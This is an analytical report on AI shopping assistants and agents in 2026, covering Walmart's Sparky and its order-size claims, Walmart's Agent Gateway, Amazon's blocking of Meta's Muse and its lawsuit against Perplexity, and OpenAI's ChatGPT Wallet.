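| Walmart's own US app, website and stores | | Live |
| Walmart in Canada | | Live since October |

Reports disagree about whether free ChatGPT users had access to Sparky. Before the launch, PPC Land said they would have access from the start. The Paypers reported that only paying subscribers had access in March. The confusion may come from OpenAI's announcement on the same day of new product-search features, which went to both free and paying users that week. A free user could therefore have seen the improved product listings without being able to open Sparky.

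PPC Land also dated the start of Walmart shopping through Gemini to 11 January, but Walmart and Google only announced "plans to launch" the service that day, first in the United States and then abroad. In early March Danker still described Sparky in Gemini as forthcoming, and later that month Walmart expected it in April. It is unclear whether it launched then, or at any time before December. Google could certainly support it by the spring, since Gap was selling through Gemini and Google had added multi-item baskets and loyalty accounts, so any delay was more likely due to Walmart or the agreement between the two companies.

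The talks about Claude, which The Paypers reported in March, have no known result. Anthropic entered shopping in October 2026 with its own product, Claude Duet, which it unveiled as Walmart opened up to outside agents, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). An outside agent shopping at Walmart can choose the products for the customer, whereas Sparky would choose them if it ran inside Claude.

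Meanwhile, Walmart kept expanding Sparky in its own shops. On 30 October it announced that customers could talk to Sparky in Spanish or French, send it photographs, and find a product in a store by making its shelf label flash. It expected to add voice across the chain by the end of the year. BNN Bloomberg's *Walmart Canada launches AI shopping assistant Sparky* (2026) reported that Sparky reached Canada the same week, more than a year after its American launch.

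## What Walmart has reported about Sparky's sales in 2026

In August 2025, two months after Sparky's launch, Doug McMillon told investors that AI had not yet affected Walmart's sales, CX Dive reported. In Walmart's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 19 February, his successor, John Furner, said that customers who used Sparky placed orders about 35% larger than customers who didn't. Walmart repeated the figure in May and raised it to 40% in August. The February figure cannot include sales through ChatGPT, because Sparky was not available there until 24 March.

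### The figures and what they count

Furner was comparing the average order value of two groups of customers in the quarter from November to January. On the same call, David Guggina, who runs Walmart's US business, said that roughly half of the app's users had used Sparky. That seems to include anyone who had tried it even once.

On a 21 May call, Furner said that weekly active users had more than doubled during the quarter, according to Barchart, which also reported that units bought through Sparky had more than quadrupled. Furner repeated the 35% figure on the same call, according to Inside Retail's *How Walmart turned delivery speed into its big advantage*. PYMNTS's *The Era of Guessing What's on the Shelf Is Over* (2026) repeated the user growth figure on 4 June, so it can look like a June result.

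The 40% figure also predates the November headlines about it. Longport's *WMT (Trans): 2.9bn tax rebate to slash prices*, a summary of the August results, reported that Sparky customers spent about 40% more per order than other customers. On 20 November, Best (2026), in *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals*, reported that using Sparky had "led to" a 40% increase in basket size. This wording attributes the increase to Sparky, while the August summary only compared two groups of customers.

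| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Furner | Average order value, Sparky users compared with non-users | About 35% higher |
| 19 February | Guggina | Share of app users who have used Sparky | Roughly half |
| 21 May | Furner | Weekly active users, change during the quarter | Up more than 100% |
| August | Walmart, with its second-quarter results | Spending per order, Sparky users compared with non-users | About 40% higher |
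| August | Walmart, with its second-quarter results | Number of users, compared with a year earlier | Up about 70% |
| November | Walmart, around its third-quarter results | Basket size | 40% larger |

The two growth figures are hard to reconcile. If weekly users doubled between January and April and did not fall afterwards, a rise of only 70% over the year to the summer would mean that Sparky had at least 18% more users in its first weeks than it had the following January. That is possible, since some people try a new button out of curiosity and don't come back. Walmart may also have changed how it counts users.

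### Why the larger orders may not be Sparky's doing

Guggina told investors that when customers use Sparky, "it drives them to build bigger baskets." But people who already have a lot to buy may be more likely to use it.

In a hypothetical case, a weekly grocery order costs $100 and a small top-up order costs $30, whether or not the customer uses Sparky. If half of the orders from Sparky users are weekly ones, their average order is $65. If 26% of everyone else's orders are weekly ones, their average is $48.20. The average for Sparky users is 35% higher, even though Sparky led to no extra sales.

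Walmart's account of how people use Sparky makes this quite likely. Sparky offers to add the items a customer buys every week, which is most useful to someone placing a big, regular order. Other people use it to find a single item, such as a phone charger, and their orders would pull the average down. The National CIO Review's *Walmart’s AI Strategy Meets the Need for Speed* reported that early use leaned towards general merchandise and later shifted towards food. That shift could have raised the gap from 35% to 40% even if Sparky got no better at selling.

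The February figure also compares customers, not orders. If a customer asks Sparky about a tent and then buys groceries through the search box, the grocery order presumably counts towards the Sparky average too. Larger orders also don't necessarily mean more spending. A customer who places four $50 orders a month spends $200, while one who places three $67.50 orders, each 35% larger, spends $202.50. Guggina said that Sparky would lead to larger and more frequent orders, but gave no figure for frequency.

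A larger order also isn't always cheaper to deliver. In Walmart's *Q1 FY '27 Buyside Investor Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, John David Rainey, described a customer who ordered 1,500 pool noodles and received them in 1,500 boxes.

On that call Rainey gave two similar comparisons. Customers who shop both online and in stores spend three times as much as those who shop only in stores, and those who also buy from marketplace sellers spend another 17%. These comparisons don't show that getting a store customer to open the app once would triple that customer's spending, and the Sparky figure deserves the same caution.

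Walmart's total online sales put a rough limit on how large Sparky's effect could have been. If half of all online orders came from Sparky users, and Sparky caused those orders to be 35% larger, online sales would have been about 17.5% higher than without it. Walmart's US online sales grew 27% in the quarter that ended in January, so everything else together would have produced growth of only 8%. But PYMNTS counted nine consecutive quarters of US online sales growth above 20% up to the spring of 2026, five of which ended before Sparky launched. It is unlikely that growth from everything else slowed that sharply just as Sparky arrived.

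This argument is evidence only against a very large effect. If Sparky users placed a tenth of the orders, a true 35% increase would add only 3.5% to online sales, which would be easy to miss among other changes. US online growth had slowed to 23% by the quarter reported in November, according to *Walmart raises its outlook for the year for the 3rd time* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). That slowdown is also weak evidence against Sparky, since household budgets and competitors' prices affect online sales too.

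Sparky probably makes orders larger, but by much less than 35%. Longport's summary describes a feature that plans a week of high-protein meals and adds the ingredients to the cart with one click, so customers may well buy items they would otherwise have forgotten. The same feature checks the customer's recent online and in-store purchases to avoid duplicates, which should make some orders smaller.

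### How Walmart could find out

Walmart controls its own app, so it could test Sparky's effect on spending much more easily than it could have tested Instant Checkout's. It could hide the "Ask Sparky" button from a randomly chosen group of customers for a couple of months and compare their spending with that of customers who still see it. As in a test of Instant Checkout, the comparison has to include people who never tap the button.

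The test should also count spending in stores, and Walmart is already collecting some of the data needed for that. PYMNTS, citing an interview in The Information, reported that to improve Sparky's predictions, Walmart was logging how people use the app in its stores.

A test with about 157,000 customers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% difference in average spending at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that the standard deviation of spending, a measure of how much spending varies between customers, is about as large as the average. More than 150 million people visit Walmart's stores or website every week, so the two groups together would include about 0.2% of them.

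Walmart could test Sparky's effect without taking it away from anyone by showing a randomly chosen group more invitations to use it. Comparing the same customers before and after they start using Sparky would improve on the published figures but would still be unreliable, because someone may first open Sparky because they have a party to plan and already intend to buy more.

Large online retailers run tests like these all the time, and Walmart very likely knows the answer. The order figures it gave investors in February, May and August only compared Sparky users with non-users.

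### No conversion rate for ChatGPT or Gemini

More than eight months after Sparky opened inside ChatGPT, Walmart does not appear to have released its conversion rate there, which is the figure most needed to judge the switch from Instant Checkout. Walmart does not appear to have released a rate for Sparky in Gemini either. By contrast, just as it was replacing Instant Checkout, Walmart disclosed that the feature converted at one third of the click-out rate.

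Guggina's comments in the autumn came closest to describing how Sparky performs inside another company's chatbot. *AI is 'reshaping' Walmart and Sparky is leading the charge* (Silberstein, 2026) reported on 8 October that he credited AI with marked gains in average order value and conversion. But he was also talking about automation behind the scenes, and credited AI with faster deliveries and better-run stores, so Sparky's performance inside another company's chatbot can't be worked out from his comments.

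The order figures can't substitute for a conversion rate. If orders through Sparky in ChatGPT were 40% larger than before but shoppers placed half as many, Walmart would sell 30% less. The conversion rate would also have to include everyone who saw a Walmart product in ChatGPT. Counting only people who had logged in would make the rate look far better, because it would leave out everyone who gave up at the login screen.

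### Photographs, shelf lights and voice

Walmart announced six additions to Sparky for US shoppers on 30 October, in time for the holidays. Most make it easier to add many items to a cart. Customers can photograph a handwritten list or export one from their phone's Notes app. They can also ask for a recipe and have the ingredients added to the cart, or ask for healthier substitutes in a recipe they already like.

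The list feature will probably widen the gap in size between Sparky orders and other orders, even if shoppers buy nothing extra because of it, because they have a good reason to photograph a list of nine items but will type "batteries" into the search box if that is all they need.

Customers can also send Sparky a picture of a problem. Rijo describes Walmart's example of a customer uploading a photo of a sweater with a hot chocolate stain. Sparky recommends a colour-safe spray and a gentle detergent, and warns the customer to test the spray on a hidden spot first because the red and green yarn could bleed. It then shows stain removers to buy. Customers can also upload a picture of an outfit or a decorated room they want to copy.

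Shop to Light, the tool that makes shelf labels flash, appeared in Walmart's app in October before it became part of Sparky, according to *Walmart ramps up Sparky features in time for the holidays* (Silberstein, 2026). It could save people a lot of wandering around a supercenter, but any sale it leads to happens at a till, so it may never be counted in Sparky's order figures.

Silberstein links the remaining addition, support for Spanish and French, to Sparky's expansion into Mexico and Canada. Voice was still due by the end of the year. The image features arrived almost 17 months after Walmart first promised them.

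### Choosing a brand for the customer

When a shopper doesn't name a brand, Sparky first checks what that person has bought before. Danker said in January that a customer who buys the same milk every week, for example, will see that brand and size recommended. Walmart's holiday-list example works the same way. For anything new to the customer, the app can show Sparky's own recommendations under the heading "Sparky's Picks".

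Walmart has not published the rules behind those picks, and they can noticeably change the bill. The $64.21 list included a $16.99 set of 100 Christmas paper plates and napkins. If the customer had written only "paper plates" and Sparky had picked a plain $5 pack, the total would have been $52.22. The Christmas set raised that total by 23%. Some of the extra money in Sparky's baskets could come from more expensive choices, which customers may or may not be happy with.

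Sparky's choice of brand can also affect later purchases. Once a customer buys a brand of plates that Sparky chose, that brand becomes part of the purchase history Sparky uses for the next list. This is convenient for a customer who likes the plates. It also makes the first pick worth much more to a manufacturer than a single sale, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to pay for it.

### Advertising in Sparky

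Rainey told investors in February that Walmart's advertising businesses brought in $6.4 billion in the year to January 2026, up 46%. Part of that growth came from buying the television maker Vizio. The total is less than 1% of Walmart's sales of more than $700 billion, but advertising is far more profitable than selling groceries. Advertising and membership fees together supplied nearly a third of operating income in the final quarter.

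Walmart's advertising revenue rose 37% worldwide in the quarter reported in May, and RTTNews' *Walmart Sees Growth In Q2, Backs FY27 Outlook After Strong Q1* put the US increase at 36%. Rainey thought Walmart could easily double its advertising revenue as a share of the goods sold through the company, which would match the best in the industry. Much of that revenue comes from brands that pay for a good position in search results. If shoppers use Sparky instead of the search box, Walmart will have to sell advertising in Sparky or lose some of that revenue.

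PYMNTS's *Sparky news and trends* reported, some time after the launch, that Walmart was considering advertisements in Sparky. When an analyst asked Furner in February how advertising would work with AI agents, he said "we're all learning as we go." Danker was much more definite two weeks later, in Walmart's Morgan Stanley transcript. The analyst Simeon Gutman suggested that advertising might disappear if software made the choices instead of people, but Danker disagreed. He said something would still have to decide which products to show and in what order, and would take advertisers' needs into account "in exactly the same way."

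Danker's argument that irrelevant advertisements don't sell is fair for search results, where a shopper can scroll past a sponsored product. But when a cart is made from a photographed list, the product is already in it. To replace it, the shopper has to notice the choice, disagree with it and look for an alternative, and many people won't do that for a minor item such as marshmallows.

The conflict can also affect the advice. In the stain example, the remedy was a spray and a detergent, both sold by Walmart. These may well be the best way to save the sweater, but an adviser with nothing to sell might first have suggested cold water and the washing-up liquid already in the kitchen, which no manufacturer would pay it to recommend.

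Store staff have always had the same conflict, and shoppers know that a shop wants to sell them things. They may be less wary of Sparky when it opens inside ChatGPT, because OpenAI promised that nobody could pay for a better place in its product results. A shopper who has just read an unpaid recommendation could easily assume that the next one, in a window within the same chat, is unpaid too. Rijo found that Walmart's announcement of 30 October did not mention advertising. Walmart would remove much of the doubt if it labelled any paid picks, as it already does with sponsored products in its search results.

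### Amazon's claims for Rufus

Amazon has made bolder claims about its own assistant, Rufus. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that 250 million customers had used Rufus that year and that people who used it while shopping were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. He also said Rufus was on track to bring in more than $10 billion a year in sales that Amazon would not have made without it.

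The 60% figure is believable as a description of who buys. Sensor Tower, an outside firm, similarly estimated that sessions in which the shopper asked Rufus one to three questions were 67% more likely than the average Amazon session to end in a purchase. But both figures have the same weakness as Walmart's order figures.

The $10 billion claim is different because "incremental" means that Amazon believes Rufus caused those sales. A company can estimate such sales properly with a randomised test, which Walmart could run on Sparky. Jassy gave the total without describing a test, so outsiders can't tell whether Amazon used one or credited Rufus with purchases that followed a conversation.

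The companies also use different measures: Amazon's 60% concerns whether a shopper buys, while Walmart's 35% and 40% concern the size of the order. Rufus could be better at persuading shoppers to buy and Sparky at increasing the size of their orders, or the difference could come entirely from which customers choose to use each assistant. Both companies' figures also come mainly from people who had already opened the retailer's app or website, and those shoppers are much easier to sell to than someone asking ChatGPT how to remove a wine stain.

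## Walmart opens its shop to outside agents while Amazon blocks them

On 21 October 2026, Walmart announced that it would let customers use other companies' AI agents to shop at Walmart and Sam's Club. A month earlier, Amazon had blocked Muse, a personal agent from Meta that can buy things for its users.

Customers could already send an agent to Walmart's website, where it signed in as them and clicked through pages designed for people. According to *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026), Walmart called this slow and error-prone. The customer's order history also did not show which purchases the agent had made.

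### Profiles, a gateway and a set of rules

Agent Profiles are meant to keep an agent's purchases separate from the customer's own in the order history. Each agent gets its own profile inside the customer's Walmart account. The customer can approve every purchase or let the agent buy within a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart compared this to adding a cardholder to a credit card. Any account holder can use a profile, with or without a Walmart+ membership, according to Reuters' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026).

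The Agent Gateway replaces the browser with a direct connection to Walmart's systems. An agent can use it to search for products, fill a cart, place an order and track the delivery. The connection uses MCP, as Walmart's app in ChatGPT does.

Walmart also published terms for agents, which Sunil (2026) describes in *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*, citing The Verge. Agents "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends", may not change the payment method, and may use only the information a task requires. Walmart will block agents that break the rules.

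The rule about intentions will be hard to enforce because Walmart sees the order but usually not the conversation that led to it. If a customer asks an agent for something nice for dinner and it buys $60 of steak, Walmart can't tell whether the customer wanted that.

### One purchase by an outside agent

Suppose a customer asks Muse to buy milk, bread and bin bags. The first time Muse uses the Gateway for this customer, Walmart automatically creates a profile for Muse. The customer then signs in to Walmart to link that profile to their account. Muse should no longer need the customer's password, so the customer can later end Muse's access without changing it.

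When Muse searches for milk, Walmart uses its record of which milk the customer usually buys to help Muse find it, but does not hand over the rest of the shopping history. Muse gets the same prices as a person would, with offers and fees shown before the purchase, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls*. Withholding the shopping history is useful at first but protects less over time, because an agent that buys a household's groceries for a year can build up much the same history from its own orders.

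By default, Walmart asks the customer to approve the order. If the customer has set a $50 limit, Muse can place the $38 order on its own, although Walmart may still ask for confirmation. Rijo notes that Walmart did not specify whether the limit applies to each order, each day or each month. An agent that placed a $38 order every week would spend about $165 a month under a $50 per-order limit, but a $50 monthly limit would allow it to place only one of those orders a month.

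Walmart handles the payment, and Muse never receives the card number. The order then appears under Muse's profile, and Muse can check on the delivery. If Muse buys the wrong bin bags, the customer can use Walmart's normal returns process.

### What had launched by December

Walmart promised Agent Profiles within a month, by about 21 November. They were still only planned on 16 November, according to *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Their launch remained unconfirmed in early December. The Gateway had started as an invitation-only beta for companies and developers. Walmart has released no sales figures for the Gateway or Agent Profiles, so the $38 order illustrates how the system is designed to work, and it isn't known whether many customers have bought this way.

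In its October announcement, Walmart listed "conversational commerce integrations with Muse, ChatGPT, Gemini and others" among the ways it already sold to customers, Rijo reported. Some form of Walmart shopping was therefore probably running in Gemini by then, but it is unclear whether that included Sparky.

### Whether Walmart has brought back what it dropped

Inside a chatbot, Sparky takes over after the first recommendation. Gemini "calls up our agent", Danker says in Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision*. An agent using the Gateway can instead do all the shopping itself, and the customer may see nothing of Walmart except a request for approval.

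| | Instant Checkout | Sparky inside ChatGPT | Agent Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the product | The customer, from ChatGPT's suggestions | The customer, from ChatGPT's and then Sparky's suggestions | The outside agent, or the customer with its help |
| Who places the order | The customer | The customer | The customer, or the agent within a limit |
| Basket | One item | The customer's shared Walmart cart | A cart filled by the agent |
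| Use of past Walmart purchases | None in the checkout standard | Sparky uses them directly | Walmart uses them to find usual items |
| Who handles the card | OpenAI and a payment processor | Walmart | Walmart |

The Gateway partly restores the kind of purchase that Walmart gave up in March, in which another company's AI helps choose the product and the customer buys without visiting Walmart's shop. But the agent can now buy several things at once, and Walmart knows which customer it is serving.

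It is unclear, however, whether an agent can add products to a cart that the customer has already started filling. If it can't, customers may again end up with separate orders and the extra parcels and shipping charges that came with Instant Checkout.

Walmart still has good reasons to offer the Gateway. Without it, many of these orders would realistically go to an agent that logs in with the customer's password and clicks through the website, or to one that shops somewhere else, rather than to Sparky. The Gateway also resembles the plan Walmart published in May 2025, in which a customer's agent would send requests to Walmart's own systems. David Bellinger, an analyst at the bank Mizuho quoted by Reuters, still called this kind of shopping "experimental" but thought support from top executives was turning it into "a real thing".

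### Amazon blocks Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, and Amazon started blocking it 12 days later, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice saying that unauthorised AI agents violate Amazon's conditions of use. Muse was available only in the United States and Canada, but Sensor Tower estimated that people had downloaded it more than 10 million times by late October, The Straits Times reported.

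Amazon complained that Meta had not asked for permission and that Muse did not identify itself while browsing. Amazon had unsuccessfully asked Meta to leave it out of the service, Sunil reported. An Amazon spokesperson told International Business Times that apps that buy for customers should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. The spokesperson compared them to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which already work this way with restaurants and airlines. Amazon also argued that outside assistants were not yet good enough and no more convenient than its own website, according to Huxiu.

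The last argument is a weak reason to block Muse. If Muse is worse than Amazon's website, people will soon stop using it to shop on Amazon, although Amazon may have to deal with some bad orders first. The complaint about identification is stronger, because a shop that cannot recognise an agent cannot limit what the agent does or trace its mistakes.

But a retailer can require agents to identify themselves without banning them. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, will admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer they act for. Home Depot was in talks with Meta about how Muse should do so, which suggests that Meta doesn't object to identification in principle.

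Amazon has also moved to restrict agents from Google and OpenAI in its shop. Meanwhile, it promotes its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, and Buy for Me, a feature that uses the same kind of software to buy products from other brands' websites for Amazon's customers.

### The case against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with the AI search company Perplexity is older and has gone to court. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop. On 31 October 2025 Amazon's lawyers demanded that Perplexity stop, and in November Amazon sued. It accused Perplexity of disguising the assistant's visits as ordinary browsing and of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

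Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that threatened its advertising and its ability to persuade customers to buy more, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reported that Perplexity also argued that the assistant did nothing a person with a browser would not do.

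The two courts that considered the question disagreed about whose permission matters. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even though users had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. Perplexity appealed, and the courts suspended the ban before it took effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

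On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed the decision. It concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon under the law. The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

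Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", but on 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon has lost its temporary ban, and the appeal judges expect its main claims to fail. The lawsuit went back to the district court, and no final judgment had emerged by early December.

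Ten days after that setback, Amazon blocked Muse. The ruling concerns whether Perplexity probably broke the law, not whether Amazon has to serve agents, so Amazon can still try to detect them and turn them away itself.

The ruling may not protect every agent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) emphasises that the court ruled on the facts of the case, which involved a browser on the user's own computer. A court might decide differently about an agent that runs entirely on its maker's computers and shops while the user is asleep.

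### Choice and security

The case for customer choice is that people already shop with tools that the shop doesn't normally get to pick. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's reading of the law. Amazon's comparison with food delivery apps doesn't fit Comet very well. A delivery app advertises a restaurant's menu to the public and often takes a cut of the price, while Comet's assistant acts for one customer who has already logged in.

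The block also limits customers less than the word "choice" may suggest, since a Muse user can still buy the product on Amazon's website. They lose some convenience and can't as easily have one agent compare Amazon with its competitors. The second loss could matter more if many people come to rely on agents to compare prices.

Amazon's security concerns have a real basis. In the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the appeals court describes how the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next. A screenshot of an order page can include a name, an address and recent purchases. Through Walmart's Gateway, an agent should receive much less because Walmart decides what to send. This is a good argument for controlling outside agents' access, but not for blocking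 them all.

### Who pays for a mistaken order

Agents will sometimes buy the wrong thing, and it is often unclear who should pay. Huxiu points out that a bank may treat such an order as authorised by the customer, which would make it hard to get the money back by disputing the charge. Fortune reported that at a conference in June, Courtney Robinson of the financial data company Akoya listed liability among the big unsolved questions holding agentic commerce back.

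Walmart's approval step prevents some mistakes, and its spending limit caps the cost of others. The returns process covers many of the rest, but it does little for someone who needed the right birthday present by Saturday. Walmart's terms, as reported so far, don't make the agent's maker responsible for compensating the customer.

Approval also has a drawback, because a customer who checks every product saves less time. In a Gartner survey cited by Huxiu, only 11% of consumers would let AI decide on low-risk everyday purchases, while 31% would let it narrow the options. Among people who had used AI shopping tools, 54% still had to check all the information.

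These results are hard to reconcile with the most ambitious forecasts. International Business Times cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that agents could "orchestrate" $900 billion to $1 trillion of US retail revenue by 2030. US online sales were $340.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1.4 trillion a year at that rate. The forecast therefore equals roughly two thirds to three quarters of current US online sales. It is plausible only if "orchestrate" includes purchases where a person decides what to buy on an agent's advice.

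### How agents choose products

Advertising revenue depends on how agents respond to what a shop shows them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and had several AI models buy from it. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, reviews and labels to measure the effect of each separately.

The models responded to prices and ratings in the same direction as people do, but some responded much more strongly than others. All of them favoured products in the top row, but different models favoured different columns. They were less likely to choose a product labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose one that the shop endorsed.

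*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., 2025), a Microsoft Research simulation of a market where AI agents represented both customers and businesses, found a cruder bias. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. The main experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

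Both experiments used models from 2025, and newer agents may compare offers more carefully. Neither involved real customers, who might overrule a bad choice. But the results suggest that agents are not neutral shoppers, and that a retailer can influence them through the order and speed of its answers.

### Advertising and customer data

If agents avoid sponsored products, brands will pay less to sponsor them. Amazon has far more to lose from this than Walmart. Its advertising revenue was about $68.6 billion in 2025, according to Huxiu, compared with Walmart's $6.4 billion in the year to January 2026. A 10% drop would cost Amazon more than Walmart's entire advertising revenue.

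Neil Saunders, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, thinks Amazon is protecting its closed system and is worried about how outside assistants would affect advertising. Greg Buzek, president of the retail research firm IHL Group, gives more weight to customer data. According to Huxiu, he thinks Muse could take Amazon's prices and descriptions without necessarily revealing who was shopping, what they wanted or why they chose one product over another. On its own website, Amazon can record all of this and use it to improve recommendations and sell advertising.

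Walmart's design partly addresses the reasonable concern about data. Because every profile belongs to a customer account, Walmart knows who is buying and can see an agent's searches. It still won't know what the customer told the agent, or which products the agent rejected at other shops. Amazon could get the same information by building a similar gateway, so the need to know its customers doesn't fully explain why it blocks agents. Advertising probably explains more, since Amazon would lose some ad revenue even if every agent identified itself.

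Walmart also benefits from Amazon's absence. When a Muse user asks for bin bags and the agent can't buy them from Amazon, Walmart has one fewer competitor for the order. Walmart may have to share some of the gain, since 80% of merchants surveyed by PYMNTS expect to pay a fee or commission on sales through agents. Walmart's terms with Meta, Google and OpenAI for the Gateway are not public.

Saunders thinks Amazon may change its mind if outside assistants begin to influence large numbers of purchases. Amazon can wait for now because most people still go to its website themselves, and many have a card and address saved there.

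## OpenAI's new payment system and the 2026 holiday season

On 13 November 2026, eight months after it abandoned Instant Checkout, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an AI agent pay on a shopper's behalf. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Instant Checkout had required shops to connect their systems to a checkout inside ChatGPT. With the wallet, the agent uses the shop's ordinary checkout and pays with a substitute card number. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet to Let AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes the launch as a renewal of OpenAI's push into AI shopping.

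### Business Hub and Business Agents

Three days earlier, OpenAI had opened a test version of its Business Hub, where companies manage how they appear in ChatGPT. A company can claim an existing listing or create one. Once verified, the company can correct public details such as its catalogue, prices and availability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026).

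A separate feature, Business Agents, answers questions about a company's goods and services. OpenAI first offered it to online shops and online-service companies in the United States. It plans to add other countries and kinds of business but has given no dates.

Both products address problems from Instant Checkout. Inconsistent product data had slowed the addition of new shops, and the Hub lets companies correct their own data. Business Agents could give a small shop some of what Walmart gets from Sparky, since shoppers can ask about a product without leaving ChatGPT. But Sparky also draws on years of Walmart purchase records, which a small shop doesn't have.

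EconoTimes presented the Hub as a move towards discovery after checkout ended. OpenAI returned to payments two days after that article. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's work on payments, told CNBC that the wallet was the "next step" after product discovery, for people who have found something they want to buy.

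### A wallet purchase, step by step

At launch, the wallet worked only through dots, OpenAI's personal AI agents that carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) also mentions agents in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, the company's coding tool.

Suppose a shopper wants a $40 cordless drill and a $15 box of screws. The shopper first saves a card in the wallet, which only has to be done once. The card must be a US-issued Visa, Mastercard or American Express, according to Steele (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*.

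The shopper then asks a dot to find the drill and screws. The dot searches, chooses a shop and prepares the order. OpenAI's own examples are buying clothes and booking a hotel, according to *OpenAI联合美国运通、万事达和Visa推出ChatGPT钱包，初期仅限美国成年Pro用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

Before the dot can pay, the shopper checks the shop's name, the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar method. The approval also creates a record that a person authorised the agent to buy these items.

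The card network now issues a payment token for the purchase. The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, so it can be entered on an ordinary payment page. The charge goes to the shopper's real card, but neither the dot nor the shop receives that card's details. The shop then sends the drill and screws and handles any return, as with other orders on its website.

The approval step should stop a dot from buying something the shopper never asked for, and a thief who picks up an unlocked phone would still have to pass the security check. Approval does less to prevent a poor choice, because the shopper sees a $40 drill but not necessarily the better one the dot passed over, and people who approve purchases every day may stop reading the details.

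OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents buy without approving each order, within limits set in advance on spending, product category or time period, Steele reports. Walmart had already designed its Agent Profiles to allow purchases within a spending limit. Andrew Lipsman complained that Instant Checkout wasn't really agentic commerce because a person still approved the order. His criticism also applies to the wallet as launched, which still requires users to approve each order.

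### Comparison with Instant Checkout

| | Instant Checkout | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Where the checkout takes place | On ChatGPT's screen, connected to the merchant's systems | At the merchant's ordinary checkout |
| What the merchant has to build | A product feed and a connection to OpenAI's standard | No new checkout, but it may need to change its security settings |
| Basket | One item | Several items, if the shop's own cart allows it |
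| Who handles returns and complaints | The merchant | The merchant |
| OpenAI's commission | 4% for Shopify merchants | None for now |
| Who could use it at launch | US users on free and paid accounts | US Pro subscribers aged 18 or over |

OpenAI made merchants much the same promise for its wallet as it had for Instant Checkout. In September 2025, it offered sellers "full control of their payments, systems, and customer relationships." For the wallet, it promised that businesses would keep their customer relationships and control of prices, delivery, returns and customer service, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). The promise fits the wallet better because the sale takes place on the shop's own pages.

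However, the shopper may never see those pages. If the shop suggests drill bits to go with a drill, the dot receives the suggestion and may not pass it on. The wallet returns the checkout to the shop, but it may not let the shop show customers more products, which was part of the reason Walmart wanted its own checkout.

Buying several items in one basket is a clearer improvement. At a shop with Walmart's delivery charges, buying the drill and screws separately, as Instant Checkout required, would cost $61.99, because the screws alone don't qualify for free shipping. If a dot put both in one cart, they would cost $55. But if the shopper already has items in a cart in the shop's app, the dot may still place a separate order. Danker's main explanation for Walmart's poor results was that purchases were split into separate orders in this way.

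The wallet relies on the shopper's card protections for disputes. If the drill arrives broken and the shop refuses a refund, the shopper can dispute the charge as usual. Similarly, Instant Checkout shoppers who paid with Link, Stripe's payment service, got the same help as for any other Link purchase, according to Link's *Instant Checkout in ChatGPT*.

The approval record is new. It should help merchants when a shopper claims never to have ordered the drill, a kind of dispute they often lose money on. It could hurt a shopper who approved the wrong drill by mistake, because it includes the approval but not the shopper's instructions to the dot. OpenAI's example of an eligible dispute is a defective item, which is easier to resolve than a mistaken approval.

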